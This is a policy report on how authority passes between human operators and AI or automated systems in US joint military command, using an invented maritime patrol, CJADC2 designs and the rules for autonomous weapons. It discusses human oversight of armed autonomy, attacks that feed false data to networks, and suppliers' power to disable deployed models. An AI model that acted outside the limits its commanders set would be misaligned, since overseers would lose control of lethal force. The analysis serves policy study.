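# Handing authority between human operators and AI systems in joint all-domain command

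## What is handed over, and between whom

A joint military operation puts forces from two or more services under one commander. Over a few hours, several people may direct the same aircraft, vessel or weapon in turn, and software now does part of the directing. A handoff transfers the right to direct a platform, task or weapon from one holder to another. The holder can be a pilot at a console, an officer in another aircraft, a ship's captain or a computer. Automation here means that a device or system does on its own what a person used to do, which is the sense used in *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard.

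Military planners divide the places where forces operate into air, land, sea, space and cyberspace domains. CJADC2 (Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control), the US effort to connect sensors, commanders and weapons across services and allies, covers all of them. "Kinetic" describes the use of physical force, such as a missile or a shell, rather than a domain. Jamming a radio or breaking into a computer is non-kinetic. Handoffs in the air and at sea mostly concern control of vehicles, while kinetic handoffs concern the decision to fire, whatever the weapon is mounted on.

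### An invented mission

The following mission is invented, and the terms below take their examples from it.

The crew of a control station on shore launch an uncrewed aircraft to patrol a stretch of sea. Once it is far from shore, they pass control of it to an officer aboard a crewed aircraft closer to the patrol area, known as an airborne controller. The uncrewed aircraft finds a boat that nobody can identify. An uncrewed vessel then takes over and shadows the boat. The boat later turns towards a warship, whose defences may fire on it. The uncrewed aircraft belongs to the Air Force, the uncrewed vessel and the warship belong to the Navy, and one joint force commander commands the forces from both.

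### What "control" can mean

Control of an uncrewed aircraft has at least four parts. A person or an autopilot steers it. Someone assigns its current task, such as searching an area of water or following a boat. Someone holds engagement authority, the right to decide that a weapon may be used against a particular target, and that need not be the person flying. Finally, a commander who may never have touched a console is accountable for the outcome, including a strike that kills fishermen by mistake.

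In everyday speech, "control" can mean either authority over forces or the activity of directing them, and American doctrine has recently tried to separate the two. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-0.1, Command and Control* (2025) defines control as a kind of authority and uses another term for the activity. Its example is AWACS, a radar aircraft whose crew guide other aircraft. People commonly say that the crew "control" the fighters, but in doctrinal terms the crew are doing battle management, which means directing weapons, sensors and support within limits that a commander has set. Because the word is ambiguous, the editors removed references to "control" that had no qualifying word attached, according to the U.S. Air Force's *AFDP 3-0.1 Summary of Changes*. A writer for the Mitchell Institute (2023), an air-power research centre, listed the confusion of command and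 control with related functions among the causes of duplicated research and testing.

Steering, tasking and the approval to fire can all pass to someone else, but a commander who delegates this work remains responsible for it. The Air Force distinguishes two ways of passing authority down. Under Distributed Control, the air component commander (the officer who runs air operations for the joint force) gives subordinate commanders the authority to plan, prepare, execute and assess operations. Under decentralized execution, subordinates only make decisions on the superior's behalf and within that superior's intent. The Air Force's example of decentralized execution is the mission commander of a large flying mission, who plans and leads the mission but, despite the title, bears no command responsibility for the units taking part. The air component commander keeps overall responsibility under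 both arrangements.

The U.S. Air Force treats the delegation of control authority as an exchange between commanders, so software cannot be a party to it. Software can steer, carry out a task, and release a weapon within limits that people have set, where the US directive on autonomous weapons allows that, but it cannot hold control in the doctrinal sense. *Reimagining Military C2 in the Age of AI* (Shanahan, 2024) describes a possible force of 2035 that combines "human command" with "AI-enabled machine control" (C2 is short for command and control). Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, quotes the official definition on his first page. To be consistent with the 2025 doctrine, though, his "machine control" has to mean steering and tasking, because reading it as authority would imply that a computer could stand in the chain of command.

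A commander can remain fully accountable for an act that he or she had no practical chance to prevent. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, sort military AI into five levels, from software that gathers data and makes recommendations up to systems that direct themselves across complex environments. As the level rises, they argue, human judgment moves away from the moment of action and into design, authorization and policy. They insist that accountability must stay with humans at every level, but in the same table they list "attribution gaps" and "loss of command clarity" among the risks of the highest one. Their essay is a proposal by two researchers at the National Defense University and reports no experiment.

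### The command relationships

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2020) traces the legal chain of command for American operations to Title 10 of the US Code. The chain runs from the President to the Secretary of Defense and then to the commanders of the combatant commands. Most of these commands cover a region of the world, and some cover a function such as transport. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff transmits orders between the Secretary and those commanders.

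Below that point the U.S. Air Force, following joint doctrine, works with a nested set of relationships, each of which contains the next.

The widest authority is called combatant command. Its holder organizes forces, assigns tasks, sets objectives, and directs joint training and logistics, but cannot give combatant command itself to anyone else. In the invented mission, the combatant commander for the region could move the whole patrol force and its supplies to another operation.

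Operational control covers organizing and employing forces, assigning tasks and setting objectives. It leaves out logistics, discipline, internal organization and unit training. A commander with operational control of the uncrewed aircraft could group it with others in a new task force and give that force an objective.

Tactical control is narrower still. It covers the detailed direction of movements and manoeuvres needed for an assigned mission, including the use of force within it. A commander with tactical control can send the aircraft to search a particular strip of water but cannot reorganize its squadron or decide how the squadron gets its spare parts.

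Support is for when neither operational nor tactical control would be appropriate. One force helps another but keeps its own commander. If the joint force commander places the uncrewed aircraft in direct support of the warship, the aircraft's unit may answer the ship's requests without going back up the chain of command each time, but the ship's captain does not gain control of the aircraft.

When the shore crew pass the aircraft to the airborne controller, the person directing it changes, but quite possibly no command relationship does. The air component commander may have tactical control both before and after the handoff, with first one battle manager and then another acting on that authority. Going from directing the aircraft to directing the uncrewed vessel is a larger legal step. The vessel belongs to the Navy, so an air officer's authority over the aircraft includes no right to send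 the vessel anywhere unless the joint force commander has arranged it.

Joint force commanders often give one officer different amounts of authority over neighbouring aircraft. They generally give the senior Air Force officer operational control of Air Force units. The same officer, acting as air component commander for the joint force, generally has only tactical control of the aircraft that other services make available.

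Authority can also come with conditions. The Air Force lets plans grant powers, often for only a limited time. It warns that too little authority may push a subordinate to act beyond the limits, and that too much may produce chaotic, uncoordinated operations. Although the publication is mainly about delegation, the Air Force acknowledges only in a footnote that it has no existing mechanism for preventing misunderstandings about delegated authority. The mechanisms it recommends include having subordinates brief the plan back to their superior and confirm that they have received their orders.

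### In the loop and on the loop

Command relationships connect people, while the phrases "human in the loop" and "human on the loop" describe a person's role in relation to a machine. A system with a human in the loop waits for approval, and one with a human on the loop acts unless a person stops it.

If a warship's defences track a boat and recommend firing but hold until an officer approves, the officer is in the loop. If the captain sets the same defences to fire on anything that meets certain criteria while an officer watches, ready to stop them, the officer is on the loop. The difference is that if the officer is distracted, confused or dead and does not respond, the weapon fires only in the second arrangement.

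An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) adds a human "near the loop", who can be in or on it as circumstances require while the machine works within its own niche. The article also points out that no clear standard exists for how much involvement counts. An officer is in the loop whether they approve a shot after glancing at a coloured symbol for two seconds or after watching the target boat on video for ten minutes and trying to raise it by radio.

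Annett and Giordano offer a stricter test, which requires a sustained ability to understand, allow, challenge or override what the system produces. This would rule out the two-second glance, or at least cast doubt on it. But they accept such an ability either at the point of decision or "through upstream design authority", and the second option is broad enough that it could include an engineer who set a threshold years earlier and knows nothing about the boat.

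### Which part of the work the machine does

Another weakness of "in the loop" is that it describes the moment of choice but little of the work that leads up to it. An older, widely cited scale by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank had a similar limit because it ranked automation in ten levels along a single line. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) used four scales instead, one for each function of a system: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each scale runs from fully manual to fully automatic, and a designer can set each one separately.

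The three machines in the invented mission might look like this:

| | Gathering information | Analysing it | Choosing | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncrewed aircraft | Cameras and radar search unaided | Software marks possible boats; a person judges what they are | The airborne controller picks where to look next | An autopilot flies there |
| Uncrewed vessel | Sensors follow the boat unaided | Software predicts the boat's course | Software picks a course that keeps its distance | The vessel steers itself |
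| Warship's defences | Radar tracks the boat unaided | Software ranks it as a threat | An officer approves or refuses fire | The weapon aims and fires once approved |

Ranking the three by overall autonomy is not very informative. The warship's defences are automatic in every column but one, so a single label such as "human in the loop" would be accurate but would hide most of how they work. By the time the officer chooses, software has decided which contacts to show and in what order. Annett and Giordano say that early AI tools in intelligence and surveillance work have already narrowed the options people perceive before any human review starts. They name no system and give no figures, so their claim is better taken as a warning than as a finding. The mechanism is still easy to see, because an officer cannot take a fishing boat into account if the software never displayed it as one.

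The division by function also affects the operators. Parasuraman and colleagues hold that automation changes human work as well as replacing parts of it. They would judge a design first by its effects on mental workload, situation awareness, complacency and the loss of unpractised skills, and then by the machine's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action. On this view, the airborne controller whose aircraft flies itself now monitors the aircraft instead of flying it. Monitoring is not obviously easier than flying, and it does little to maintain flying skills.

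### Four kinds of handoff

The giver and the receiver can each be a person or a machine, so there are four kinds of handoff. They differ in what is handed over and in what is likely to go wrong.

A person hands over to a machine when the airborne controller sets the uncrewed aircraft to fly a search pattern by itself. The controller gives up steering but still decides the task, having chosen the pattern. This is the most comfortable of the four handovers to begin, because the person also chooses when it happens. The difficulty lies in the instructions the controller gave the machine for unplanned events.

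When a machine hands control to a person, the person doesn't choose the timing. Say the uncrewed vessel has followed the boat for an hour when the boat suddenly stops. The vessel's software has no rule for this and alerts an operator, who has been busy with something else. The operator gets control of the steering immediately, but needs more time to understand where the boat was heading and how the vessel had been responding.

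When the shore crew pass the aircraft to the airborne controller, one person hands control to another through consoles and data links. What they have told each other about who has control must match which console the aircraft will accept commands from. If it doesn't, two people may be trying to direct the aircraft, or nobody may be. Briefing a plan back to the person who gave it helps confirm what was said, but it doesn't confirm the aircraft's settings.

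One machine hands a task to another when the uncrewed aircraft sends the boat's position to the uncrewed vessel and the vessel goes after the boat, with no person in between. The task passes from the Air Force to the Navy in a few seconds. Only commanders can exchange control authority, so the vessel's permission to act must come from an order or plan that someone approved beforehand, not from the aircraft. Anyone who later asks why the vessel was there would have to start with that order or plan.

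There is no handoff when the warship only receives the aircraft's video. Information can be shared with everyone while the right to decide stays where it was, and some planners want this arrangement. The Mitchell Institute's *Distributed Judgment* (2026) recommends tightly coupled information and loosely coupled decision authority, with decisions tightly coupled only where the risk demands it. Under this scheme, the warship's captain could watch the boat approach through the aircraft's camera but would have no right to turn the aircraft.

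## Where joint all-domain plans place authority

In the invented mission, an Air Force aircraft found a boat and a Navy vessel followed it. Each service has its own command system, with its own data, planning schedule and chain of approval, so even this simple exchange would take some coordination. American planners have tried to connect these systems for about a decade, and have made more progress on moving data than on deciding who may act on it.

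### The planning problem

*Joint All-Domain Command and Control for Modern Warfare* (Lingel, Hagen and colleagues, 2020), a study for the research organization RAND, examines the problem from the Air Force's side. The Air Force plans its part of a campaign in air operations centres, large headquarters staffs that work for the air component commander. Each centre works to a 72-hour cycle. While one team runs today's missions, others prepare the orders for the next two days, and flying units receive their part of the orders more than ten hours ahead. Meetings between commands, legal reviews and the choice of aircraft and munitions take up much of the cycle.

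This works well against stationary targets, but poorly against moving ones or when the enemy can achieve its aims in 60 hours. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, 79 percent of the points aircraft were meant to hit belonged to targets outside the regular planning cycle.

The software makes things worse because an operations centre uses more than 40 applications on three to ten networks. The two most widely installed are a chat program and ordinary office software, and neither has an interface with the other applications.

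The approval process is harder to fix than software. Land and naval forces have their own commanders under the joint force commander, but space and cyber forces mostly answer to other chains of command. Some of their capabilities need the approval of the Secretary of Defense or the President. A cyber operation may also need permission from the National Security Agency to use its infrastructure. Liaison officers coordinate between the different schedules and procedures, often in special facilities because the material is too secret for the centre's usual network. A faster data link would deliver a request sooner but would not give the recipient the authority to approve it. Lingel and colleagues thought automation might synchronize the timelines, but found it harder to imagine software resolving the differences in procedure.

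### From multi-domain command to CJADC2

The Air Force's early work on the problem, which it called multidomain command and control, evolved into JADC2. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin later signed the department's first JADC2 strategy, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research centre. McGiffin (2024), an Army captain who teaches at West Point, writes in *Mission (Command) Complete* that the strategy aims to help joint commanders "sense", "make sense" and "act".

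The services then built their own parts. The Air Force has the Advanced Battle Management System, the Army has Project Convergence and the Navy has Project Overmatch. The Marine Corps (2025) added Project Dynamis, in partnership with the Navy's project. A joint team monitors the work, but each programme reports to its own service.

McGiffin writes that relatively junior offices with flexible budgets can move quickly, but that the services may pay for the same thing twice or build systems that need patches before they can exchange data. He notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, had already given similar advice about the Air Force's system. He answers these concerns by saying that the joint team has coordinated the early work effectively and that the department could centralize development later.

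*Pentagon achieves ‘minimum viable’ version of CJADC2, Hicks says* (Demarest, 2024) reports that Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced in February 2024 that a "minimum viable capability" for CJADC2 was ready. It came out of the Global Information Dominance Experiments, a series that the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office had revived in 2023 and was repeating about every 90 days. Hicks called the capability fast and extremely reliable but, citing security, would not say where it was or what it was for. The department's fiscal 2024 budget plan included $1.4 billion for CJADC2. Outsiders cannot tell from her announcement whether any decision moved from one officer to another or whether the same officers got better data.

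CDAO's *CJADC2* describes the effort as a series of connected capabilities rather than a single system, with links to the command systems of key allies. CDAO sets standards and aligns requirements, funding and purchases, and it says development is continuing. The description mentions no new command relationship. It presents CJADC2 as a way to help a joint commander decide, but does not specify how much decision-making the commander should delegate. Planners have offered at least three answers to that question.

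### A headquarters that sees everything

One approach is to let senior commanders make more of the decisions themselves. CNAS describes a version in which commanders in the rear are continuously connected to front-line sensors, cloud software controls vehicles and weapons remotely, and a swipe of a finger can launch a coordinated attack from several domains.

McGiffin explains why this might make sense. Commanders used to delegate authority because headquarters were too far from the fighting to learn about events and respond in time. If sensors and software remove the delay, they also remove that reason to delegate. He cites General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, who led US Northern Command during the early response to COVID-19 and credited JADC2 with giving him "decision superiority". The example supports the claim that pooled data helps a senior commander, but it is much weaker evidence about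 combat, where an enemy can jam radios.

A central headquarters removes handoffs between levels of command, but an enemy strike on it would force a very large handoff to another site. Lingel and colleagues point out that the air operations centres in Hawaii and Germany, which would support a war against China or Russia, are in unhardened buildings above ground. Every centre has to plan for a backup site, but Lingel's team expects a significant delay while staff assess the damage and hand over, and many of the people best qualified to run the air campaign might be among the casualties.

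### Operations centres organized by function

Niewood, Lee and Grant (2021), in *Envisioning a New Command & Control (C2) Architecture for All-Domain Operations*, propose dividing authority by task instead of by military service. They wrote for MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. In their design, several all-domain operations centres around the world work with distributed battle management teams. They illustrate the design with two fictional wars.

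In the first war, the joint force commander appoints one subordinate for each function, such as surveillance, fires (strikes with missiles, guns and aircraft) or space control. Each may task forces from any service. The fires commander, an Army general, can task Air Force strike aircraft as well as Army missiles. The surveillance commander tasks sensors in space, on land and at sea.

A mobile missile launcher then goes through the system like this:

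1. A satellite detects a flash that may be a launch. Software alerts missile defences and creates a task to photograph the area.
2. Software asks the available sensors what they could do, compares their estimates and picks an aircraft. An officer has already approved the wider surveillance plan.
3. Software on the aircraft identifies the launcher. A display interrupts a human analyst, who confirms the identification.
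4. The coordinates go automatically to the fires staff, with an estimate of how long they will stay valid.
5. Software matches weapons to targets. A fires officer reviews, changes and approves the plan, and an Army hypersonic missile battery prepares to launch.

The case for this design is that the surveillance commander can use the best-placed sensor without having to request it from the service that owns it. That removes many handoffs between services, but it adds handoffs between functions, because different commanders are now responsible for finding a target, striking it and checking the damage. Some forces also have to serve two commanders, so someone must decide who gets an aircraft when both want it. In the second war, for example, the Navy's P-8 patrol aircraft are split between surveillance and other maritime work, and some fighters go to missile defence.

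The people in the stories do not always get much time. A space control officer agrees to reassign a cyber protection team, and the network notifies the teams before she can say so aloud. In the second war, the strike staff compare an Army battery with an Air Force bomber and send the battery an automatic order to attack a destroyer. No officer is described approving that shot, though the step may have been left out of the story. Lingel and colleagues say more explicitly that they want decision-makers on the loop.

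The stories illustrate how the design is meant to work, but they are not evidence that it would. The arrangement is described as causing difficulties when first fielded, many of which were solved through exercises that are also fictional.

### Human command with machine control

Shanahan's future force, described earlier, combines human command with machine control. A commander sets the purpose and limits, and software directs the machines within those limits. The Cipher Brief's *A Path to Understanding Autonomy in Defense Technology*, a column for people who buy and finance military technology, gives two examples of these limits. A cautious commander might tell a system to search an area and identify the enemy. In a major war, with no civilians present, a commander might tell it to identify and destroy targets there.

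The attraction is that one person can direct many machines, which can keep working when people would need sleep. The commander no longer has to hand each vehicle from one operator to the next, but must hand over a whole task at the start, with instructions that cover what happens later. If the instructions don't cover a problem, the machine must hand it back.

War on the Rocks' *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* proposes that the Pentagon organize AI agents, which are models equipped with tools, memory and the ability to plan, into units under human commanders. Since agents cannot be held accountable for their actions, commanders would hold all authority and be responsible for every risk. They would first have to learn what each agent can do, which is not straightforward. The article notes that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, solved a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts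 but failed twice on a task that takes a person ten seconds. The writer also runs agents on his home computers that try to buy cheap AI hardware before scalpers get it. This is some evidence that agents can follow a standing instruction, but it doesn't show that they could do so in combat.

None of these writers discusses the invented patrol. Their designs would probably divide it up as follows:

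| | Central headquarters | Centres organized by function | Human command, machine control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sends the vessel after the boat? | An officer at headquarters who is watching the aircraft's video | The surveillance staff, who task both the aircraft and the vessel | Software, under orders the commander gave before the patrol |
| Who decides whether the warship fires? | Headquarters, unless it has left the decision to the captain | The staff responsible for defence, or the captain under their orders | The captain, or software within limits the commander set |
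| Which handoff needs most care? | Headquarters to captain, if the link fails | Surveillance staff to defence staff, as the boat turns | Software to a person, when the boat does something the orders did not cover |

### Mission command

Officers disagree about the designs partly because of mission command, the American practice of telling subordinates what to achieve and leaving them to work out how. Mission command depends on competent subordinates, mutual trust and a superior who accepts some risk. Some officers think shared data would strengthen it, while others think the data would let generals run a platoon from another continent.

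McGiffin expects authority to move up the chain of command. He calls the layers of command between the top and the front "extraneous and cumbersome" in a fully connected force. Autonomous machines may also replace some subordinate units, which would reduce the need for mid-level commanders. But he thinks tactical units will need more freedom than mission command usually allows, so the middle of the hierarchy loses authority to both ends. He does not explain whose decision prevails when a general and a lieutenant have the same information but disagree.

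Niewood and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from similar technology. They want decentralized command with "conditions-based" authorities, or powers that depend on circumstances. For example, a captain might gain the right to retask a nearby drone whenever headquarters has been silent for ten minutes. In their plan, the surveillance commander states an intent, and subordinate leaders build it into the algorithms that assign sensors.

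Turning a commander's intent into a list of priorities for an algorithm changes what intent means. A lieutenant who knows why the general wants missile launchers found can drop the search when something more dangerous turns up, but an algorithm given the list will keep looking for launchers unless someone included that exception.

McGiffin also underrates what the middle layers do. According to Lingel and colleagues, planning staffs keep aircraft out of each other's way, arrange refuelling, coordinate with allies and check that strikes are lawful. Missions that skip much of this work because the target appeared too late are less efficient and riskier. A general who bypasses the middle layers still needs people or software to do the work. Software may take over part of it, which would help McGiffin's argument, but he would need to show that it can.

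Neither side reports an experiment comparing the two ways of using the same network. Better data makes it easier for a general to interfere and for a lieutenant to manage without the general. Which happens more will depend on the written limits on each of them and on whether the general respects those limits when a mission is going badly. The Mitchell Institute's proposal to share information widely while leaving most decisions where they are addresses this problem directly, but a general with that information will still be tempted to interfere.

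### The fragility objection

A connected force gives the enemy more links to attack. McGiffin divides the path from detection to attack into sensing, communicating, processing, deciding and acting, and treats each step as a vulnerability. A tank carries out all five behind its own armour. If a satellite detects the target, a distant headquarters decides and a ship fires, the commander has more options, but the enemy can stop the attack by disabling the satellite, the headquarters or a communications link.

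The problem is most obvious in the Pacific, where planners worried in 2020 that orders written in Hawaii might not reach units in Guam, Japan or the Philippines. Lingel and colleagues report that much military communication beyond the line of sight uses leased channels on commercial satellites.

Niewood and colleagues rely on redundancy and delegation. Their network has several communication paths, and forces that lose contact continue with their planned tasks under mission orders. Sensors and weapons that can still reach each other form "local markets" and trade tasks without a higher headquarters. This is a sensible way to handle broken links, but it is less convincing when a working link carries false data. In their first story, the enemy inserts false data into the shared picture of the battlefield, and they never explain how anyone separates it from the real data.

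Subordinates can take over during a blackout only if they have practised making decisions. If the central headquarters makes every important choice while the network is up, subordinates will have little experience of using authority when they most need it.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

Some authority would also go to a four-star Autonomous Warfare Command, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on 30 September 2026 to spread autonomous and robotic systems across the military (Military Times, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*, 2026). It would have "service-like authorities", meaning some of the powers that the Army or Navy has over money, purchases and careers. A department release, *Hegseth Unveils Six Major Initiatives at Quantico Speech* (2026), describes it as a functional combatant command, due by 1 October 2027. Each service will also set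 up a component command (Myers and Tucker, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026).

Project Agincourt is a one-year effort to prepare the new command, led by Owen West, who took leave as director of the Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL senior chief. The project builds on an office for unmanned systems that the Pentagon created three months before the speech. The Department of Defense's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* gives that office oversight of the missions and funding of two existing drone organizations but leaves their staff in their current place in the department.

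West and Strasiser set out the next steps in a memo of 30 November, which Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, obtained:

- by 4 December 2026, send implementation guidance to the joint force and direct the services on careers in robotics
- by 31 December 2026, confer with Congress on the proposed acquisition and service-like authorities
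- by 7 January 2027, nominate a commander
- by 1 October 2027, reach initial operational capability, the point at which the command can start work in a basic form.

Sources disagree on whether creating a new unified combatant command requires a statute. Vincent writes that it does. The National Law Review cites section 161 of Title 10, under which the President may create one and must notify Congress within 60 days, and gives Donald Trump's re-establishment of Space Command in 2019 as a recent precedent. The second account is more persuasive on this point because it identifies the legal power and a case of its use. The Senate would still have to confirm the commander, and the special budget and acquisition powers may need legislation. West and Strasiser wrote that the secretary could delegate "available authorities" if Congress did not act.

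It is not yet settled who would direct the command's forces in an operation. Several signs suggest that it would mainly prepare forces for other commanders to use. Its approved mission is largely to work with industry to build and sustain unmanned systems. Ryan (2026) reports in *Project Agincourt and the New US Autonomous Warfare Command* that, under Hegseth's founding memo, it will support the existing regional commands. The Army plans to put autonomous units into its aviation, armour, artillery and other formations, according to the National Law Review. Those units would most naturally fight alongside the rest of their formations.

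Other signs suggest a larger role. Before the announcement, The Cipher Brief's *The Pentagon’s $54 Billion Bet on Autonomous Warfare* cited internal documents about a joint command that would coordinate drone, aircraft and vessel operations across all domains. The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed a similar body, the Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command. Common Dreams' *Have You Even Heard of RASCOM?* quotes the committee's chairman, Roger Wicker, as saying it would standardize how the services use unmanned systems in combat. The article also quotes critics who expect the committee's version to duplicate existing work, including the retired Marine officer Gary Sampson, who warned that it would face the usual incentives to expand its mission.

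"Support" could describe two arrangements, so the word leaves unclear who would control the drones. The new command could transfer them to a regional commander, who would then have operational control, or it could keep control and fly missions at that commander's request. Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, which Ryan offers as a model, both develop drones and carry out long-range strikes. An American organization built that way would have reason to keep control of at least some of its forces.

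For a joint force commander, the second arrangement could resemble how cyber forces work now, where useful capabilities belong to another chain of command and liaison officers negotiate for their use. In the invented mission, the uncrewed aircraft and vessel might then have the same owner, making the handoff between them easier. But the warship's captain would have to ask one more headquarters while a boat was turning towards him.

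## Deciding what a machine may do without asking

A commander with authority over an armed machine still has to decide how much it may do before checking with a person. For American weapons, the main rules are in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*. Under the current version, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), officials decide whether the directive covers a weapon, which class the weapon belongs to and whether senior leaders must approve it. The directive does not require a human to approve every shot.

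### Sorting the weapons

The directive applies to weapons with some autonomy, including guided munitions that can pick their own targets. It excludes cyber capabilities, mines, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator guides by hand, and unarmed platforms, however autonomous. If the uncrewed aircraft and vessel in the invented mission carry no weapons, the directive covers only the warship's defences.

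The US Department of Defense classifies these weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Its software may find, track and rank possible targets, time the shot and guide the missile, as long as the operator decides what to hit. An autonomous weapon, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Operator-supervised weapons, which operators can stop before they do unacceptable damage, still count as autonomous.

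Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* roughly equates semi-autonomous weapons with a human in the loop and operator-supervised ones with a human on the loop. The captain can set the warship's defences to work either way. A weapon with both modes counts as autonomous, so a developer cannot avoid review by pointing to its semi-autonomous mode.

The meaning of "specific target group" is less clear. A particular flotilla qualifies, but a general class of targets, such as one model of tank, does not. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then hunt for individual tanks, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group a person selected. The directive sets no time or distance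 after which targets stop counting as the same group.

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must agree both times. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them before fielding. Four kinds of weapon can skip this senior review and go through ordinary channels:

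- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode intended to work autonomously
- operator-supervised weapons that protect crewed ships and vehicles or occupied bases from time-critical or massed attacks, by firing at materiel (roughly, equipment)
- operator-supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels, also by firing at materiel
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against materiel.

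Defences that shoot down missiles aimed at the warship fit the exemption for crewed ships. The boat is a harder case because it is equipment with people in it, and the directive relies on a separate Pentagon dictionary to define "materiel". The captain could not settle the question alone, because combatant commanders must ensure that nobody uses or modifies a weapon outside the exemptions without senior approval.

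Developers need a new review if they substantially change an approved weapon's algorithms, intended targets or operating environment. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

None of this bans any autonomous weapon outright. Just Security interprets the directive to mean that the United States does not currently authorize offensive, fully autonomous weapons, but concedes that the department has never said so directly. The text shows only that such a weapon would need senior approval or a waiver. DefenseScoop says the department has largely not disclosed which weapons have gone through the process, so one could have passed without the public knowing.

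### What "appropriate" judgment requires

The central requirement is that a weapon be designed to let its commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. A captain could exercise that judgment by studying the area, the weapon and the likely targets, and then switching on automatic fire for twenty minutes. The captain might never see the missile that the ship shoots down. A rule that a human must approve each shot would forbid this, even though the captain's decision might involve more thought than an officer gives to the fortieth approval in one night.

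The department has never specified what level is appropriate. Just Security cites a 2016 statement in which American diplomats at the United Nations said the standard was deliberately vague because the right level changes with the environment. That is reasonable for a weapon used both in mid-ocean and near a fishing port, but the vagueness also makes the standard hard to enforce, since almost any arrangement could be appropriate in some environment.

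The duties that accompany the phrase are more specific. A weapon must finish its engagements within a time and area consistent with what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must stop or get more input from an operator. Operators need controls they can readily understand, feedback on the weapon's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The services must certify that operators have the necessary training, and lawyers must review the weapon. Reviewers also look at realistic tests.

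The department defines minimizing failure as reducing the probability and consequences of unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission's objectives. It does not expect these measures to eliminate mistakes, and the definition explicitly rules out making a weapon safer by never firing it.

### The 2026 memorandum and the supplier's off switch

Donald Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. It gave the defense secretary 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required annual reviews after that. One aim was to adopt AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The memorandum defines the chain of command as a succession of individuals, which fits the Air Force's view that software cannot hold command authority. The deadline for the update was 3 September, but no updated directive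 appears to have become public by 4 December 2026, so the 2023 text is still the latest version outsiders can examine.

The memorandum also addresses the company that supplies the software, which is outside the chain of command but could still hold control. Agencies must ensure that no company or adversary can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. On a stricter reading, the government could approve only modifications, and no company could keep an off switch even with approval.

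If the software that marks boats in the uncrewed aircraft's video runs on a supplier's servers, the supplier could cripple the patrol by closing an account, even though no commander gave it that power.

The clause followed a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered vendors in January to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon then took coercive measures, which Liang calls unprecedented, against the company. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* reports that the memorandum would bar a company from withdrawing a deployed model on its own,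 even over safety concerns.

This makes military sense, because a captain cannot plan a defence around software that a supplier might switch off halfway through. But the supplier may be the first to discover a dangerous fault, and it would then have to persuade an official before changing the model. The memorandum sets no deadline for the official to answer.

The memorandum treats refusing to supply a model for some purpose separately from switching it off during a mission. Agencies must, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they may grant waivers of up to a year. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* observes that the memorandum places accountability for military AI with the chain of command rather than external regulators. With suppliers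 also losing their leverage, most of the remaining checks would be inside the government.

### How fast to change the rules

The administration argues that earlier governments stifled AI adoption with bureaucracy while competitors fielded their own systems with little regard for human oversight. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) also cites "surging demand" for AI within the national security agencies. Hegseth made a similar argument in a September speech covered by The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*: "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it."

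*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington research centre CSIS, argues that Russia gains experience from every engagement in Ukraine and that the United States cannot match this by deliberating. It recommends that American forces start experimenting now in their own training and exercises, which would put fewer civilians at risk than learning in combat. However, the paper first says that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, though Russia has come closest, and later describes Russia as already fielding fully autonomous systems. How far behind the United States is depends on which statement is right.

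Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, objected in a letter to Hegseth a week after Trump signed the memorandum. He argued that a rushed update could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. After such an incident, the United States could also lose its bases in another country or the right to fly over it, so an enemy would have a reason to cause one deliberately by manipulating a hastily fielded weapon. Gallego asked Hegseth to say by 26 June whether the department had assessed this threat, whether it had briefed allies about autonomous weapons in or crossing their territory, and who was working on civilian harm.

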